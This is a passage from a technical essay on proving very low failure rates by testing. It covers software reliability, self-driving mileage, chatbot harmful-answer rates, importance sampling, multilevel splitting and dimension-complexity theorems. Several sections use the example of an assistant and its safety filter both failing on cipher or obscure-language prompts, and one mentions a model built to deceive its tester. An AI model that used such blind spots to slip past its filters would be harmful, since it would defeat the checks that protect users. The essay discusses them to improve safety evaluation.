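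This approach depends on the versions failing independently, and Butler and Finelli show that feasible testing can't establish that at these rates. If each version fails once in 10^5 hours, independent versions would fail together about once in 10^10 hours. If they actually fail together once in 10^7 hours, a century of testing would probably still show no joint failures. An engineer who took this as evidence of independence would overestimate the average time between joint failures about a thousandfold.

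Real programs tend to fail together. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson that Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others. If version A fails on an input, that input is probably hard, so version B is more likely to fail on it too.

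The same reasoning applies to an AI assistant with a separate filter that checks its answers. If the assistant gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 10,000, the filter misses one harmful answer in 10,000, and the two fail independently, the combined failure rate is 10^-8. But a prompt in an obscure language may cause both to fail. To certify 10^-8 without assuming independence, a developer has to test the assistant and filter together on about 300 million prompts.

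### What a clean record is worth

Littlewood and Strigini ask how long a program that has run for t0 hours without failing will go on running. They use Bayesian statistics, in which the tester starts with a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it with the results. For a tester who starts out with no useful knowledge, the probability that the program will survive another t hours is

t0 / (t0 + t).

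After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is a 50% chance of another 1,000 without one. For a 50% chance of surviving 10^9 hours, the tester must already have observed 10^9 failure-free hours. For a 95% chance, the failure-free testing must have lasted 19 times as long as the future period.

A tester with some prior knowledge can do better, but almost all of the improvement comes from that knowledge. In the simplest version of Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a tester who starts with even odds that the program will survive m hours will, after t0 hours without failure, have even odds that it will survive another m + t0 hours. A thousand failure-free hours therefore move the median from 999,000 hours to a million. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that a tester who needs a median of 10^6 hours but can test for only 10^3 hours essentially has to believe the median is 10^6 hours before testing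 starts.

They looked for evidence that could justify so strong a belief. A developer's good record helps only a little. If a development method has produced n successful systems out of n, and the assessor knew nothing about it beforehand, the probability that the next one will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the next system still has one chance in twelve of failing. Engineers in other fields can build in a safety margin, for example by making a bridge strong enough for twice the expected load. This works because bridges respond continuously to load. Software has no clear equivalent of load, and changing one bit of its input can change the output completely.

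Butler and Finelli saw two options and liked neither. Society could accept lower reliability requirements, or engineers could stop trying to demonstrate ultra-high reliability by experiment. IEC 61508, the main international standard for safety-related electronics, reflects this dilemma. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of the standard highly recommends probabilistic testing at its most demanding safety level, while another recognises that showing ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

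### Miles without a death

The best-known application of the zero-failure rule to machine learning is a RAND Corporation report on self-driving cars. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) treats each mile as a test and each death as a failure. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so p0 is 1.09 × 10^-8. At 95% confidence, the rule requires 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

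Estimating a fleet's death rate to within 20% takes even more driving, because a tester would have to observe about 96 deaths. If the fleet is as safe as human drivers, this takes 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars. Less serious events are much easier to measure. Police and other records show 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a fleet does no worse.

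Ten years later, Waymo's cars have driven nearly all of the 275 million miles, with 271.3 million covered without a driver by the end of June 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had in the five metropolitan areas it analysed. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, found 81% fewer per mile in a separate study of 50 million miles. Waymo still hasn't driven enough miles to give a separate figure for deaths.

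*Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026) describes a death in September 2025, when a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and was hit by another car. Few people would blame the Waymo car, but RAND's figure for human drivers includes all road deaths, regardless of fault. If that death counts, the Clopper-Pearson bound requires about 435 million miles. A fleet exactly as dangerous as the human average would have at most one death in 271 million miles about 21% of the time. The comparison is also rough because Waymo's figures cover only city streets, while RAND's benchmark covers all roads.

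### A chatbot with 1.2 billion users

Chatbots now handle so many requests that the same problem arises even when no single request is as critical as a flight. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) gives the company's total as 1.2 billion weekly users. If each user sends one request a week, OpenAI's models receive about 62 billion requests a year. Suppose some kind of answer is so harmful that the company will tolerate only one a year on average. Then p0 is about 1.6 × 10^-11, and the zero-failure rule requires about 2 × 10^11 clean tests.

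This is three years' worth of requests, and it would be three years' worth for a service of any size, because p0 is one divided by the yearly traffic and the rule requires 3/p0 tests. If users send a hundred requests a week, as some do, the tolerated rate falls by a factor of 100 and the number of tests rises by the same factor. A company can't wait three years for the result, since it will probably have replaced the model several times by then.

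It could try to simulate the three years. If a test uses 1,000 tokens and a million tokens cost one dollar, 187 billion tests cost about $187 million, which is expensive but not impossible. At a hundred requests per user per week, the cost is almost $19 billion. Grading adds to this, and no panel of humans can read 187 billion answers. The tests also have to be independent and resemble real requests, which is harder to believe as the number of tests grows.

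The company could also tolerate more failures. If it allowed a thousand harmful answers a year, it would need only 187 million tests, which a large developer can probably run. A thousand failures a year would be a remarkably good record for some kinds of failure, such as rude answers, but might not be acceptable for instructions that help someone build a biological weapon.

### Adding a prior belief

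Most developers know something about a system before they test it. "Conservative Bayesian inference" is meant to use this knowledge without requiring the assessor to invent the rest. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2020) applies it to RAND's problem.

An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a complete prior distribution, which gives a probability for every possible range of failure rates. Nobody can justify one in such detail, and when failures are rare, the arbitrary details can determine the result. Zhao and colleagues ask the assessor for only one main belief, the probability b that the failure rate is already at or below an engineering goal g. In their example, g is a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers. They also assume that no car can have a rate below 10^-15, because tyres burst and engines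 fail. Like Salako and Zhao's method for correlated tests, theirs uses the worst prior distribution that fits these beliefs, so it reports the lowest confidence consistent with them.

If no deaths occur, the worst prior puts probability b exactly on the goal g and the rest just above p0, where a bad car is hardest to tell from a good one. Each clean mile then slightly favours the goal, and for small rates the number of miles needed for 95% confidence is about

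n = ln[19(1 − b)/b] / (p0 − g).

The 19 comes from the 95% confidence level, which corresponds to odds of 19 to 1. When p0 equals the human death rate, Zhao and colleagues report 69 million miles at b = 90% and 476 million at b = 10%. The other rows in the table use the same formula.

| Prior belief that the car meets the goal | Miles without a death for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
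| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

An assessor who gives the car an even chance of meeting the goal needs almost the same number of miles as RAND's 275 million. A more confident assessor needs fewer, and one who is already 95% sure needs none. (The two kinds of confidence have different meanings. RAND's is the probability of rejecting a bad car, while the Bayesian's is the probability that this car is good.)

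The last row shows the main objection to the method in its simplest form. Cutting RAND's 275 million miles to 69 million, a factor of four, requires a 90% belief in a death rate of about one in ten billion miles. Anyone who can justify that belief has already mostly shown that the car is safe. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the belief could come from a simple safety system, such as one that brings the car to a stop, which engineers can verify without relying on machine learning. They acknowledge that nobody has yet found a way to support beliefs strong enough for the reliability now wanted.

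*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a system-safety mailing list by someone who had worked on a reanalysis of RAND's problem, replies that ignoring everything except the mileage is even less realistic. It points out that nobody would develop a vehicle without taking many precautions, which justify some confidence before it drives. But it concedes that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on how confident one was beforehand.

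I find the assumption matters even more after a failure. If one death has occurred, showing a death rate below 4.12 × 10^-9 per mile takes about 1.15 billion miles with the Clopper-Pearson bound, and 3.88 billion with conservative Bayesian inference, even with b = 90%.

The worst prior is now one that gives good cars a death rate of 10^-15. Deaths are almost impossible at that rate, so a single death is strong evidence that this is not a good car. The 10^-15 was only a rough guess at how often tyres and engines fail, but it now affects how many miles are needed.

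The method also can't support any claim stronger than the goal. An assessor whose only belief is about a rate of one in ten billion miles will never become confident in a rate of one in a hundred billion, however far the car drives. For the chatbot, a 90% belief that the true rate is 100 times below the tolerated 1.6 × 10^-11 would cut the number of tests needed from 187 billion to about 47 billion.

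### Testing where failures are likely

Another approach is to choose inputs that are more likely to fail and then correct for the choice. Statisticians call it importance sampling. The tester draws inputs from a distribution Q instead of D, and gives each one the weight w(x) = D(x)/Q(x). As long as Q can produce every failing input that D can, the failure rate is

p = E[f(x) w(x)], with x drawn from Q,

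so the tester can estimate it by averaging f(x) w(x) over the sample. An input that is a million times more common in the tests than in use counts for a millionth as much.

Suppose the assistant that gives harmful answers only to requests in cipher fails on every such request, and that one request in a billion is in cipher. Plain testing would need about 384 billion prompts to estimate the failure rate to within 10%. A tester who suspects ciphers can draw half of the prompts from ordinary traffic and half from cipher requests, and weight each cipher request by about 2 × 10^-9. About 400 prompts are then enough for the same precision.

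For this to work, the tester has to know how common cipher requests are under D, since the weight depends on it. A log of conversations too short to include any cipher requests doesn't show how common they are. The tester also has to know which kinds of requests the assistant fails on. Suppose it also fails on requests in some rare dialect, which make up one in 100 million. The 400 prompts will almost certainly include none of them, and the estimate will be 11 times too low. The tester can't detect this error from the results, because the cipher prompts alone give a stable average.

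Although input dimension doesn't matter in plain testing, it affects the weights. If D and Q both choose the coordinates independently, an input's weight is the product of d ratios, one per coordinate. Suppose each coordinate is 0 or 1 with equal probability under D, and is 1 with probability 0.65 under Q. The average weight is always 1, but the average squared weight is 1.099 for one coordinate and 1.099^d for d of them. That is about 12,500 at d = 100 and about 10^41 at d = 1,000. A few inputs then have enormous weights, and nearly all the others have weights close to zero. The tester will probably never draw the inputs that dominate the average, so most samples give an estimate that is far too low.

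High dimension doesn't always cause this problem. The ideal Q draws only failing inputs, in proportion to their probability under D. Every weight then equals p, and one test gives the exact answer. But a tester who could construct this Q would already know p. Any practical Q differs from the ideal, and small differences in many coordinates multiply. If Q changes only a few coordinates and leaves the rest as they are under D, the weights depend only on those few and stay manageable. Wu and Hilton use information from inside the model to find a good Q.

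### Reaching a rare failure in stages

Multilevel splitting breaks one very rare event into a series of less rare ones, and it doesn't require guessing where the failures are. Webb and colleagues introduced it for neural networks in 2018, in work on image classifiers. AISI still recommends that work as background on estimating low probabilities.

The method needs a score s(x) that shows how close the model came to failing on input x. For an image classifier, the score can be the network's output for the most likely wrong class minus its output for the right one. The classifier fails when the score reaches zero. Suppose the true failure rate is 10^-9 and the tester works with 1,000 inputs at a time.

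1. Draw 1,000 inputs from D, run the model on each, and record the scores.
2. Set the first level at the score that the top 100 inputs reach. A random input reaches it with probability of about 0.1. Discard the other 900.
3. Make ten copies of each surviving input, which brings the number back to 1,000.
4. Change each copy slightly at random and run the model again. If the new score is below the level, undo the change. Otherwise, accept or reject it by a rule that keeps the inputs distributed as they are under D, apart from the requirement to stay above the level. Repeat this many times, until the copies have moved well away from each other.
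5. Set the next level at the score that the top 100 of these new inputs reach. An input above the first level reaches the second with probability of about 0.1. Discard, copy and change the inputs as before.
6. Stop when at least 100 of the 1,000 inputs have reached a score of zero. Multiply the probabilities of all the levels.

For a rate of 10^-9, this takes nine levels, the last of which is failure, and the estimate is 0.1^9 = 10^-9. If each copy goes through 100 changes between levels, the procedure uses about 801,000 runs of the model. In the ideal case, where the copies become fully independent, the estimate has a standard error of about 28%. Plain testing would need about 12 billion runs for the same precision. A rate of 10^-18 would take 18 levels and only about twice as many runs, because the number of runs grows with the number of levels rather than with 1/p.

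Splitting works when some quantity rises gradually before the failure, like the load on a bridge. Ordinary software rarely has such a quantity, but a neural network often does, because it calculates a number for every possible output before choosing one. For a language model, the score could be the probability it gives to a harmful answer, and the random changes could replace one token at a time. The tester then needs to see output probabilities as well as the text. If the grader gives only a yes or no, every harmless answer gets the same score, and splitting is no better than plain testing.

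Even with a graded score, the estimate can be wrong. In the cipher example, changing the wording of an ordinary request may bring it no closer to failure until the whole request is in cipher. The 1,000 inputs will then move towards whatever other failures raise the score, or their scores will stop rising. If the model has two separate groups of failing inputs and none of the first 100 survivors can reach the second group, the estimate leaves that group out. The copies may also stay too similar, particularly when inputs have many coordinates and each change has to be small to be accepted.

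For these reasons, splitting gives an estimate, not a certified bound. The zero-failure rule holds for every possible model, including one designed to deceive the tester. But the accuracy of splitting depends on how the score behaves between ordinary inputs and failing ones, which the tester usually can't check without finding the failures by other means.

### Extrapolating from the worst cases

A developer may be able to learn something about rare failures without observing any. A model can answer the same prompt in different ways, so *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) assigns each prompt an "elicitation probability", the chance that the model responds to it with the behaviour in question. These probabilities vary greatly between prompts, and the method uses the largest ones in a test sample to forecast how large they will get in a bigger sample. Wu and Hilton addressed a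 narrower problem, estimating how often a model would produce one particular token.

In an invented example, a tester measures the elicitation probability of 1,000 prompts. One in ten has a probability above 10^-8, one in a hundred is above 10^-6.5, and the highest is 10^-5. None of the prompts is likely to produce a harmful answer in a test, but each tenfold increase in the number of prompts raises the highest probability by a factor of about 32. If this trend continues, the worst of a million prompts will have a probability of about 10^-0.5, or 32%, and a harmful answer becomes quite likely at that scale.

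A tester can calculate such a small probability without waiting for the model to produce the harmful answer. A language model assigns a probability to each next token, and multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a particular answer gives the probability of that answer. This works less well for a broad category such as "helps with a crime", because many different answers belong to it and the tester would have to add up all their probabilities.

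The forecast is sensitive to the slope. If each tenfold increase raised the highest probability by a factor of 10 instead of 32, the worst of a million prompts would have a probability of 1%. Only a few prompts determine the slope, so an error this large is easy to make. The line also can't stay straight forever, because a probability can't exceed 1, and in this example the line would reach 1 before ten million prompts. A tester therefore has to choose a scale on which the extremes follow a line for longer, and the choice affects the forecast.

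The larger assumption is that prompts outside the sample follow the same pattern as those in it. If one request in 100 million is in cipher and always gets a harmful answer, a sample of 1,000 or even a million will probably contain none of them, so the fitted line won't reflect them. The chatbot with 62 billion requests a year would receive about 620 of them in that time.

Butler and Finelli made a similar objection to reliability models in 1993. Experiments at measurable failure rates can show that such a model is wrong, but not that it holds at rates too low to measure. A developer can check a forecast by extrapolating from 1,000 prompts to a million and then running the million. If the forecast is accurate, that is some reason to trust the method when extrapolating from a million to a billion, though this check would also have missed the cipher requests.

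## What information-based complexity proves about high dimensions

The number of random tests needed to bound a failure rate doesn't depend on the input dimension d. For many classes of functions, though, mathematicians have proved that the number of function values needed to compute an average grows exponentially with d. These results are compatible because the exponential counts apply when a fixed rule chooses the test points, and they concern the hardest function in the class, which may be one that an adversary built around those points.

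### What n(ε, d) measures

Information-based complexity starts with a class of functions for each input dimension d. The class contains every function the tester considers possible before testing, such as all functions that change slowly. The task is to compute the average of a function f from this class over the unit cube, the set of points whose d coordinates all lie between 0 and 1. An image is such a point once its brightness values are rescaled to that range.

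An algorithm picks n points, evaluates f at them, and turns the values into an answer. *Approximation of Functions* (Krieg and Ullrich, 2026) describes this as a measurement followed by a reconstruction. The reconstruction may be any function of the n values, however hard to compute, so a lower bound on n holds even for a tester with unlimited computing power. The lower bounds below also allow the tester to choose each point after seeing the earlier values.

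The algorithm's error is the largest gap, over all functions in the class, between its answer and the function's true average. The number n(ε, d) is the smallest n for which some algorithm has an error of at most ε. Novak (2014) surveys what mathematicians know about n(ε, d) in *Some Results on the Complexity of Numerical Integration*. The table shows the usual degrees of tractability and gives an example of how n might grow with d when ε is fixed.

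| Degree | Condition on n(ε, d) | Example | d = 100 | d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curse of dimensionality | at least c(1 + γ)^d for some positive c and γ, once ε is small enough | 2^d | 10^30 | 10^3,010 |
| Weak tractability | ln n(ε, d) / (d + 1/ε) tends to 0 as d + 1/ε grows | e^√d | 22,026 | 3 × 10^43 |
| Polynomial tractability | at most C d^q / ε^r for some constants C, q and r | d^2 | 10,000 | 10^8 |
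| Strong polynomial tractability | at most C / ε^r, without d | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Weak tractability rules out exponential growth in d and in 1/ε, but as the example shows, the counts can still be hopeless in practice.

### A function that hides from every test

The simplest proof of the curse of dimensionality concerns Lipschitz functions, whose values can't change faster than their inputs. If no coordinate of the input changes by more than 0.1, the value of such a function f changes by at most 0.1. In symbols, |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ max_i |x_i − y_i|, where the maximum serves as the distance between x and y.

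1. Suppose the algorithm has tested n points and seen the value 0 every time. Even an algorithm that adapts to earlier results has a definite list of points for this case.
2. Let h(x) be the distance from x to the nearest tested point. This function is in the class, and it is 0 at all n tested points.
3. The points where h is at most t lie in n small cubes with side 2t, one around each tested point. Their total volume is at most n(2t)^d, so h is greater than t on at least 1 − n(2t)^d of the unit cube.
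4. The average of h is the integral of that fraction over t. Integrating from 0 to T = n^(−1/d)/2, where the bound reaches zero, gives an average of at least T − T/(d + 1), which equals d/(2d + 2) · n^(−1/d).
5. The function −h is also in the class and also 0 at every tested point. The algorithm therefore gives the same answer for h and −h, and for one of them its error is at least the average of h.

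No algorithm can beat this bound, and a regular grid attains it whenever n = m^d for a whole number m. The tester cuts the cube into m^d equal cells, tests the centre of each and averages the results. Novak credits the exact formula to Maung Zho Newn and Sharygin (1971). *The Curse of Dimensionality for Numerical Integration of Smooth Functions* (Hinrichs, Novak and colleagues, 2012) traces the resulting curse to Sukharev.

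For an error of 0.1, the formula requires n to be at least (5d/(d + 1))^d.

| Dimension d | Fixed points needed for a guaranteed error of 0.1 | Random points for a root-mean-square error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 25 |
| 2 | at least 12 | 25 |
| 5 | at least 1,256 | 25 |
| 10 | at least 3.8 million | 25 |
| 20 | at least 3.6 × 10^13 | 25 |
| 100 | at least 3 × 10^69 | 25 |

Changing the shape of the input set wouldn't help. *Algorithms and Complexity for Functions on General Domains* (2019) covers any region of volume 1 and again finds that Lipschitz functions need at least (c/ε)^d values, for some constant c.

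### What randomness buys

The last column of the table follows from a bound on the standard deviation. The values of a Lipschitz function on the unit cube differ by at most 1, so their standard deviation is at most 1/2. The average of n independent random values therefore has a root-mean-square error of at most 1/(2√n), which is 0.1 for n = 25.

For any 25 points, even randomly drawn ones, some Lipschitz function is 0 at all of them and has a large average. But an adversary can build that function only after seeing the points. If the function is fixed before the tester draws the points at random, the draw is unlikely to misrepresent it badly.

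*Optimal Algorithms for Numerical Integration* (Novak, 2023) gives an exact limit for the related problem of reconstructing a whole periodic Lipschitz function. If the adversary can see the points before choosing the function, random sampling does slightly worse than a grid. In high dimensions, it needs about one and a half times as many points for the same error. Randomness helps only when the adversary must choose the function before seeing the points.

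Novak distinguishes between getting a small error on each function for most random draws and finding a single draw that gives a small error on every function at once. Randomness makes the error fall at a faster rate only in the first case, where the function is fixed before the draw. For the same reason, a model has to be fixed before the tester draws the sample.

Monte Carlo doesn't need the Lipschitz condition. For any function with values between −1 and 1, its root-mean-square error is at most 1/√n, so 1/ε² random values are enough for an error of ε in any dimension. For ε = 0.1, that is 100 values. Mathé found that the best possible method for this class divides the sum of the values by n + √n instead of n. This pulls the answer slightly towards zero, but reduces its variance by more than enough to compensate. The worst-case error is exactly 1/(1 + √n), so 81 values are enough for ε =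 0.1, and no randomised method can guarantee that error with fewer. Averaging bounded functions is therefore strongly polynomially tractable in the randomised setting.

### Bakhvalov's rates

In 1959 Bakhvalov worked out how much a tester gains if the function is smooth. He considered functions whose partial derivatives up to order k are all at most 1 in absolute value. As n grows, the smallest possible error falls in proportion to n^(−k/d) with fixed points and n^(−k/d − 1/2) with random points.

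Both rates can be explained by dividing the cube into 2n equal cells and putting a smooth bump in each, pointing either up or down. The limits on the derivatives force narrow bumps to be low, so each one changes the overall average by only about n^(−k/d − 1). With n values, the tester can learn the direction of at most n bumps. An adversary who knows the test points can make the other n bumps all point the same way, which shifts the average by n times as much, or about n^(−k/d). If the adversary doesn't know the points, they can choose the directions at random. Most of the unseen bumps then cancel out, leaving about √n times the effect of one bump, or n^(−k/d − 1/2).

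Suppose k = 2. In one dimension, halving the error takes about 1.4 times as many fixed points or 1.3 times as many random ones. In 100 dimensions, it takes 2^50 (about 10^15) times as many fixed points, but only 3.8 times as many random ones. Plain Monte Carlo takes four times as many in any dimension, so smoothness of this kind barely helps a randomised tester when d is 100.

To reach the better rate, the tester uses half of the function values to build an approximation to f whose average is easy to calculate. The tester uses the other half to measure how much f differs from the approximation at random points. If the approximation is good, the differences are small, and fewer points are needed to estimate their average accurately.

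Bakhvalov's rates describe how the error falls as n grows in a fixed dimension. The curse of dimensionality is about how many values a tester needs for a fixed error as d grows. The rates don't settle that because they leave out constant factors that depend on d and k.

### Small error with high confidence

A root-mean-square error of 0.1 doesn't guarantee that any particular estimate is within 0.1 of the truth. A tester may want the estimate to be that close with probability 1 − δ, where δ is one in a million. Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the standard deviation, shows that 25/δ tests are enough, or 25 million. Hoeffding's inequality also uses the fact that the values lie between 0 and 1, and shows that 726 are enough.

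Kunsch, Novak and Rudolf (2018), in *Solvable Integration Problems and Optimal Sample Size Selection*, show that the number of tests can grow with ln(1/δ) instead of 1/δ for much larger classes of functions, including unbounded ones. Their method splits the sample into groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages. The median can be far off only if at least half of the averages are, which quickly becomes improbable as the number of groups grows. For functions with standard deviation at most σ, the number of tests is proportional to (σ/ε)² ln(1/δ) when ε is small.

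Kunsch and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, using functions that take only two values, as a failure indicator does. To estimate a failure rate to within one percentage point, a method must be able to tell a model that fails on 49% of inputs from one that fails on 51%. At 95% confidence, their argument gives a minimum of about 3,300 tests on average. The fixed sample from Hoeffding's inequality has 18,445 tests, so the room for improvement is less than a factor of six.

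Choosing the inputs carefully doesn't lower this minimum or the count for the zero-failure rule. Under similar assumptions, Kunsch and colleagues prove that no randomised method, even one that adapts to earlier results, is better than independent random sampling at telling these two kinds of function apart. If nearby inputs usually give the same result, though, another method may do better.

For smooth functions, the confidence a tester demands also affects the value of randomness. Kunsch and Rudolf (2018), in *Optimal confidence for Monte Carlo integration of smooth functions*, find that, for Bakhvalov's class, the smallest possible error is proportional to

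n^(−k/d) · min{1, √(ln(1/δ)/n)}.

The tester gains the square root by drawing points at random. This advantage disappears when δ is about e^(−n), because the square root is then 1. In the bump example, a tester who demands this much confidence has to allow for all the unseen bumps pointing the same way. With 1,000 tests, δ would have to be about 10^(−434), so this limit hardly matters in practice.

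### Smoothness does not remove the curse

A Lipschitz function can have sharp corners, and the hidden function h has many. Hinrichs and colleagues proved that the curse remains even if the class contains only smoother functions, which had been an open problem for years. For functions with all derivatives up to order k bounded by 1, the number of fixed points needed grows at least as fast as d^(d/(2k + 3)), which is faster than any fixed number to the power d.

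Their proof again constructs a function whose nonzero values the tests miss. It starts with a function that is 0 close to every tested point and rises to 1 farther away. "Close" means within a small multiple of √d, since two random points in the cube are typically about 0.4√d apart. If the multiple is small enough, the balls around the tested points fill an exponentially small part of the cube, so the function is 1 on almost all of it. To smooth the function, Hinrichs and colleagues replace each value with the average over a small ball around that point, and repeat this k times. Each round makes the function differentiable one more time. The function remains 0 at the tested points because it was 0 throughout a neighbourhood of each.

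*Product rules are optimal for numerical integration in classical smoothness spaces* (2016) shows that regular grids are close to the best choice for these classes. According to Novak, the number of points needed is now known to be of order (c·d/ε)^(d/k), where c depends only on k. He also gives an explicit lower bound for k = 2. At ε = 0.1, this bound is too weak to be useful for d = 10, but it is about 3 × 10^11 points for d = 100 and more than 10^633 for d = 1,000.

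Even extremely smooth functions can suffer from the curse of dimensionality. Novak describes a class, analysed by Vybíral, of functions that combine only a constant, one sine wave and one cosine wave in each coordinate. The squared error with n fixed points is at least 1 − n/2^d. Always returning 0, without testing any points, gives an error of 1. Reducing this to 0.71 takes 2^(d − 1) points, which is about 6 × 10^29 for d = 100. Novak's 2014 survey listed as open whether the curse holds for functions whose derivatives of every order are bounded by 1.

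### Coordinates that matter less and less

All these classes treat the coordinates alike. In 1998 Sloan and Woźniakowski asked what happens if some matter more than others. They gave each coordinate j a weight γ_j, with the largest weights first. For a function of one variable, they required that

(average of f)² + (1/γ) × (average of f′²) ≤ 1,

where f′ is the derivative. If γ is tiny, f must be almost constant. For functions of many variables, the penalty on a joint effect of several coordinates is one divided by the product of their weights. A joint effect of three coordinates with weight 0.01 gets a penalty of a million, which practically excludes it from the class.

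They then calculated how well n random points would do against the worst function in the class. Averaged over all possible draws, the squared error is

[(1 + γ_1/6)(1 + γ_2/6) ⋯ (1 + γ_d/6) − 1] / n.

Some set of n points must do at least as well as the average. If the tester uses that set, the error bound is guaranteed for every function in the class, with no randomness. The table shows how many points are enough, by this argument, for an error of 0.1.

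| Weights | d = 10 | d = 100 | d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal to 1 | 368 | 495 million | 9 × 10^68 |
| γ_j = 1/j | 60 | 133 | 241 |
| γ_j = 1/j² | 28 | 30 | 30 |

The sum of the weights determines which of these cases applies. If the sum stays bounded as the number of coordinates d grows, as with weights 1/j², the problem is strongly polynomially tractable. If it grows like the logarithm of d, as with 1/j, the number of points grows like a small power of d. Novak adds that no algorithm achieves strong polynomial tractability when the sum is unbounded.

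Thirty points is about what Monte Carlo needs for a typical error of 0.1, so at this accuracy, assuming a weighted space doesn't save many tests compared with random sampling. The assumption gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on chance, but only for functions in the class. The tester has to know which coordinates matter and how quickly their importance declines, and can't confirm this from n function values. The argument proves only that a good set of points exists, but later researchers found ways to construct such sets.

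### A mortgage in 360 dimensions

Financial firms compute high-dimensional averages every day. In 1992 Joseph Traub of Columbia University obtained the details of a collateralised mortgage obligation, a security that passes payments from a pool of home loans to investors. Goldman Sachs had set its parameters. The loans ran for 30 years, and the value of each of the security's ten parts was an average over 360 variables, one for each month.

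Spassimir Paskov, Traub's doctoral student, compared Monte Carlo with quasi-Monte Carlo, which replaces random points with fixed ones that fill the cube more evenly. Leading experts advised against quasi-Monte Carlo in high dimensions. The classical bound on its error is proportional to (ln n)^d / n, and for d = 360 and a million points this expression is about 10^404. But Paskov found that quasi-Monte Carlo was consistently better than Monte Carlo. In later tests by Papageorgiou and Traub on the hardest part of the security, quasi-Monte Carlo needed 170 points to match the accuracy of Monte Carlo with 2,700.

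In 1997, Caflisch, Morokoff and Owen proposed as an explanation that the function has 360 variables but a low effective dimension, meaning that a few coordinates, or small groups of them, account for nearly all of its variation. This is plausible for a mortgage. A change in interest rates in the first month can affect 30 years of payments, while a change in the last month affects only the final payment, and investors discount distant payments. Sloan and Woźniakowski's weights express a similar idea.

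Low effective dimension may explain the mortgage result, but quasi-Monte Carlo can also succeed without it. Papageorgiou and Traub tested an integral from physics in which all variables matter equally. With 500 points, quasi-Monte Carlo reached an accuracy that took a standard numerical method about 220,000. In 2005 Tezuka constructed functions with the highest possible effective dimension for which quasi-Monte Carlo still converges quickly. It fails on some other functions with high effective dimension, and there is still no general account of when it succeeds.

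The mortgage case shows that a worst-case bound can be far too pessimistic about a function that people want to average in practice. The case is less useful for testing AI models, because quasi-Monte Carlo points are not independent, so the zero-failure rule doesn't apply to them, and because good results on securities don't provide a confidence level for a failure rate.

### Boxes that jump

Star discrepancy measures how evenly points fill the unit cube. If they are spread evenly, a box of volume 0.3 inside the cube should contain about 30% of them. The star discrepancy is the largest difference between a box's volume and its share of the points, over all boxes with one corner at the origin and sides parallel to the axes.

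In 2001 Heinrich and colleagues proved that C·d/ε² points are enough to achieve a star discrepancy of at most ε in d dimensions. Aistleitner later showed that C = 100 is sufficient, which gives 3.6 million points for 360 dimensions and ε = 0.1. Hinrichs proved that the number of points needed grows at least in proportion to d. The problem, which treats all coordinates equally, is therefore polynomially tractable but not strongly so. The discrepancy of n random points is typically proportional to √(d/n), which is about as low as the theorem requires.

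This theorem is unusual because it covers discontinuous functions. Each box has an indicator function that is 1 inside and 0 outside, and the discrepancy is the worst error in estimating the average of any of these functions. The number of points needed depends on d because one set of points has to work for every box at once, and describing a box takes d numbers. For a single box chosen beforehand, with random points, that number wouldn't depend on d.

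### Why a failure indicator falls outside most of the theorems

A failure indicator also jumps from 0 to 1 at the border between acceptable and failing inputs, however small the change of input. It is therefore not a Lipschitz function and has no derivative at the border, so it doesn't belong to Bakhvalov's smooth classes or to the weighted spaces of Sloan and Woźniakowski. The theorem about boxes allows jumps, but there is no reason to expect a model's failing inputs to form a box with a corner at the origin.

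Many theorems in the field also assume that the class is convex and symmetric, meaning that it contains the average of any two of its functions and the negative of each. Bakhvalov proved that under these conditions, a tester with fixed rules gains nothing by adapting to earlier results. The class of failure indicators satisfies neither condition, since the average of two indicators can take the value 1/2 and the negative of one can take the value −1. A tester therefore can't assume that Bakhvalov's result holds for failure indicators.

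With no conditions on where the failures lie, fixed test points are even less useful than they are for Lipschitz functions. Suppose there are N equally likely prompts and a fixed rule selects n of them. If none of the n prompts produces a failure, the failure rate could be anything from 0 to 1 − n/N. The midpoint of that range has the smallest worst-case error, but this error is guaranteed to be at most 0.1 only if the tester has run at least 80% of all prompts. Monte Carlo gives a root-mean-square error of at most 0.1 with 25 prompts, because it requires only that the values be bounded.

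A tester could try to make the theory apply by replacing the indicator with a smoother function. An image classifier calculates a score before it decides, and the score may change gradually even where the decision jumps. The average score is not the failure rate, however. A ramp that rises from 0 to 1 as the score approaches the failure threshold is more useful, because its average is an upper bound on p. But if the ramp can change L times as fast as the functions in the Lipschitz table, the required number of fixed points rises by a factor of L^d. With L = 10 and d = 10, the 3.8 million points become 3.8 × 10^16.

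Smoothness is also harder to define for functions of text, because token values have no natural order. We first have to choose how to measure the distance between two words.

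## Guarantees for every input, and their exponential cost for neural networks

For some purposes, a failure rate is the wrong thing to measure. If a face-recognition lock opens for one wrong photograph in a million, a burglar who can work out which photograph that is can open it. Because the burglar searches for failing inputs, their low probability under the test distribution offers no protection. A uniform guarantee would protect against this search because it covers every input.

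Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022) wrote *Learning ReLU Networks to High Uniform Accuracy Is Intractable* with this kind of use in mind. Their examples include facial identification, numerical solutions of scientific equations, and any model whose inputs in use differ from those in training. They ask how many function values are needed for a uniform guarantee when we know only that a neural network of a certain size computes the function.

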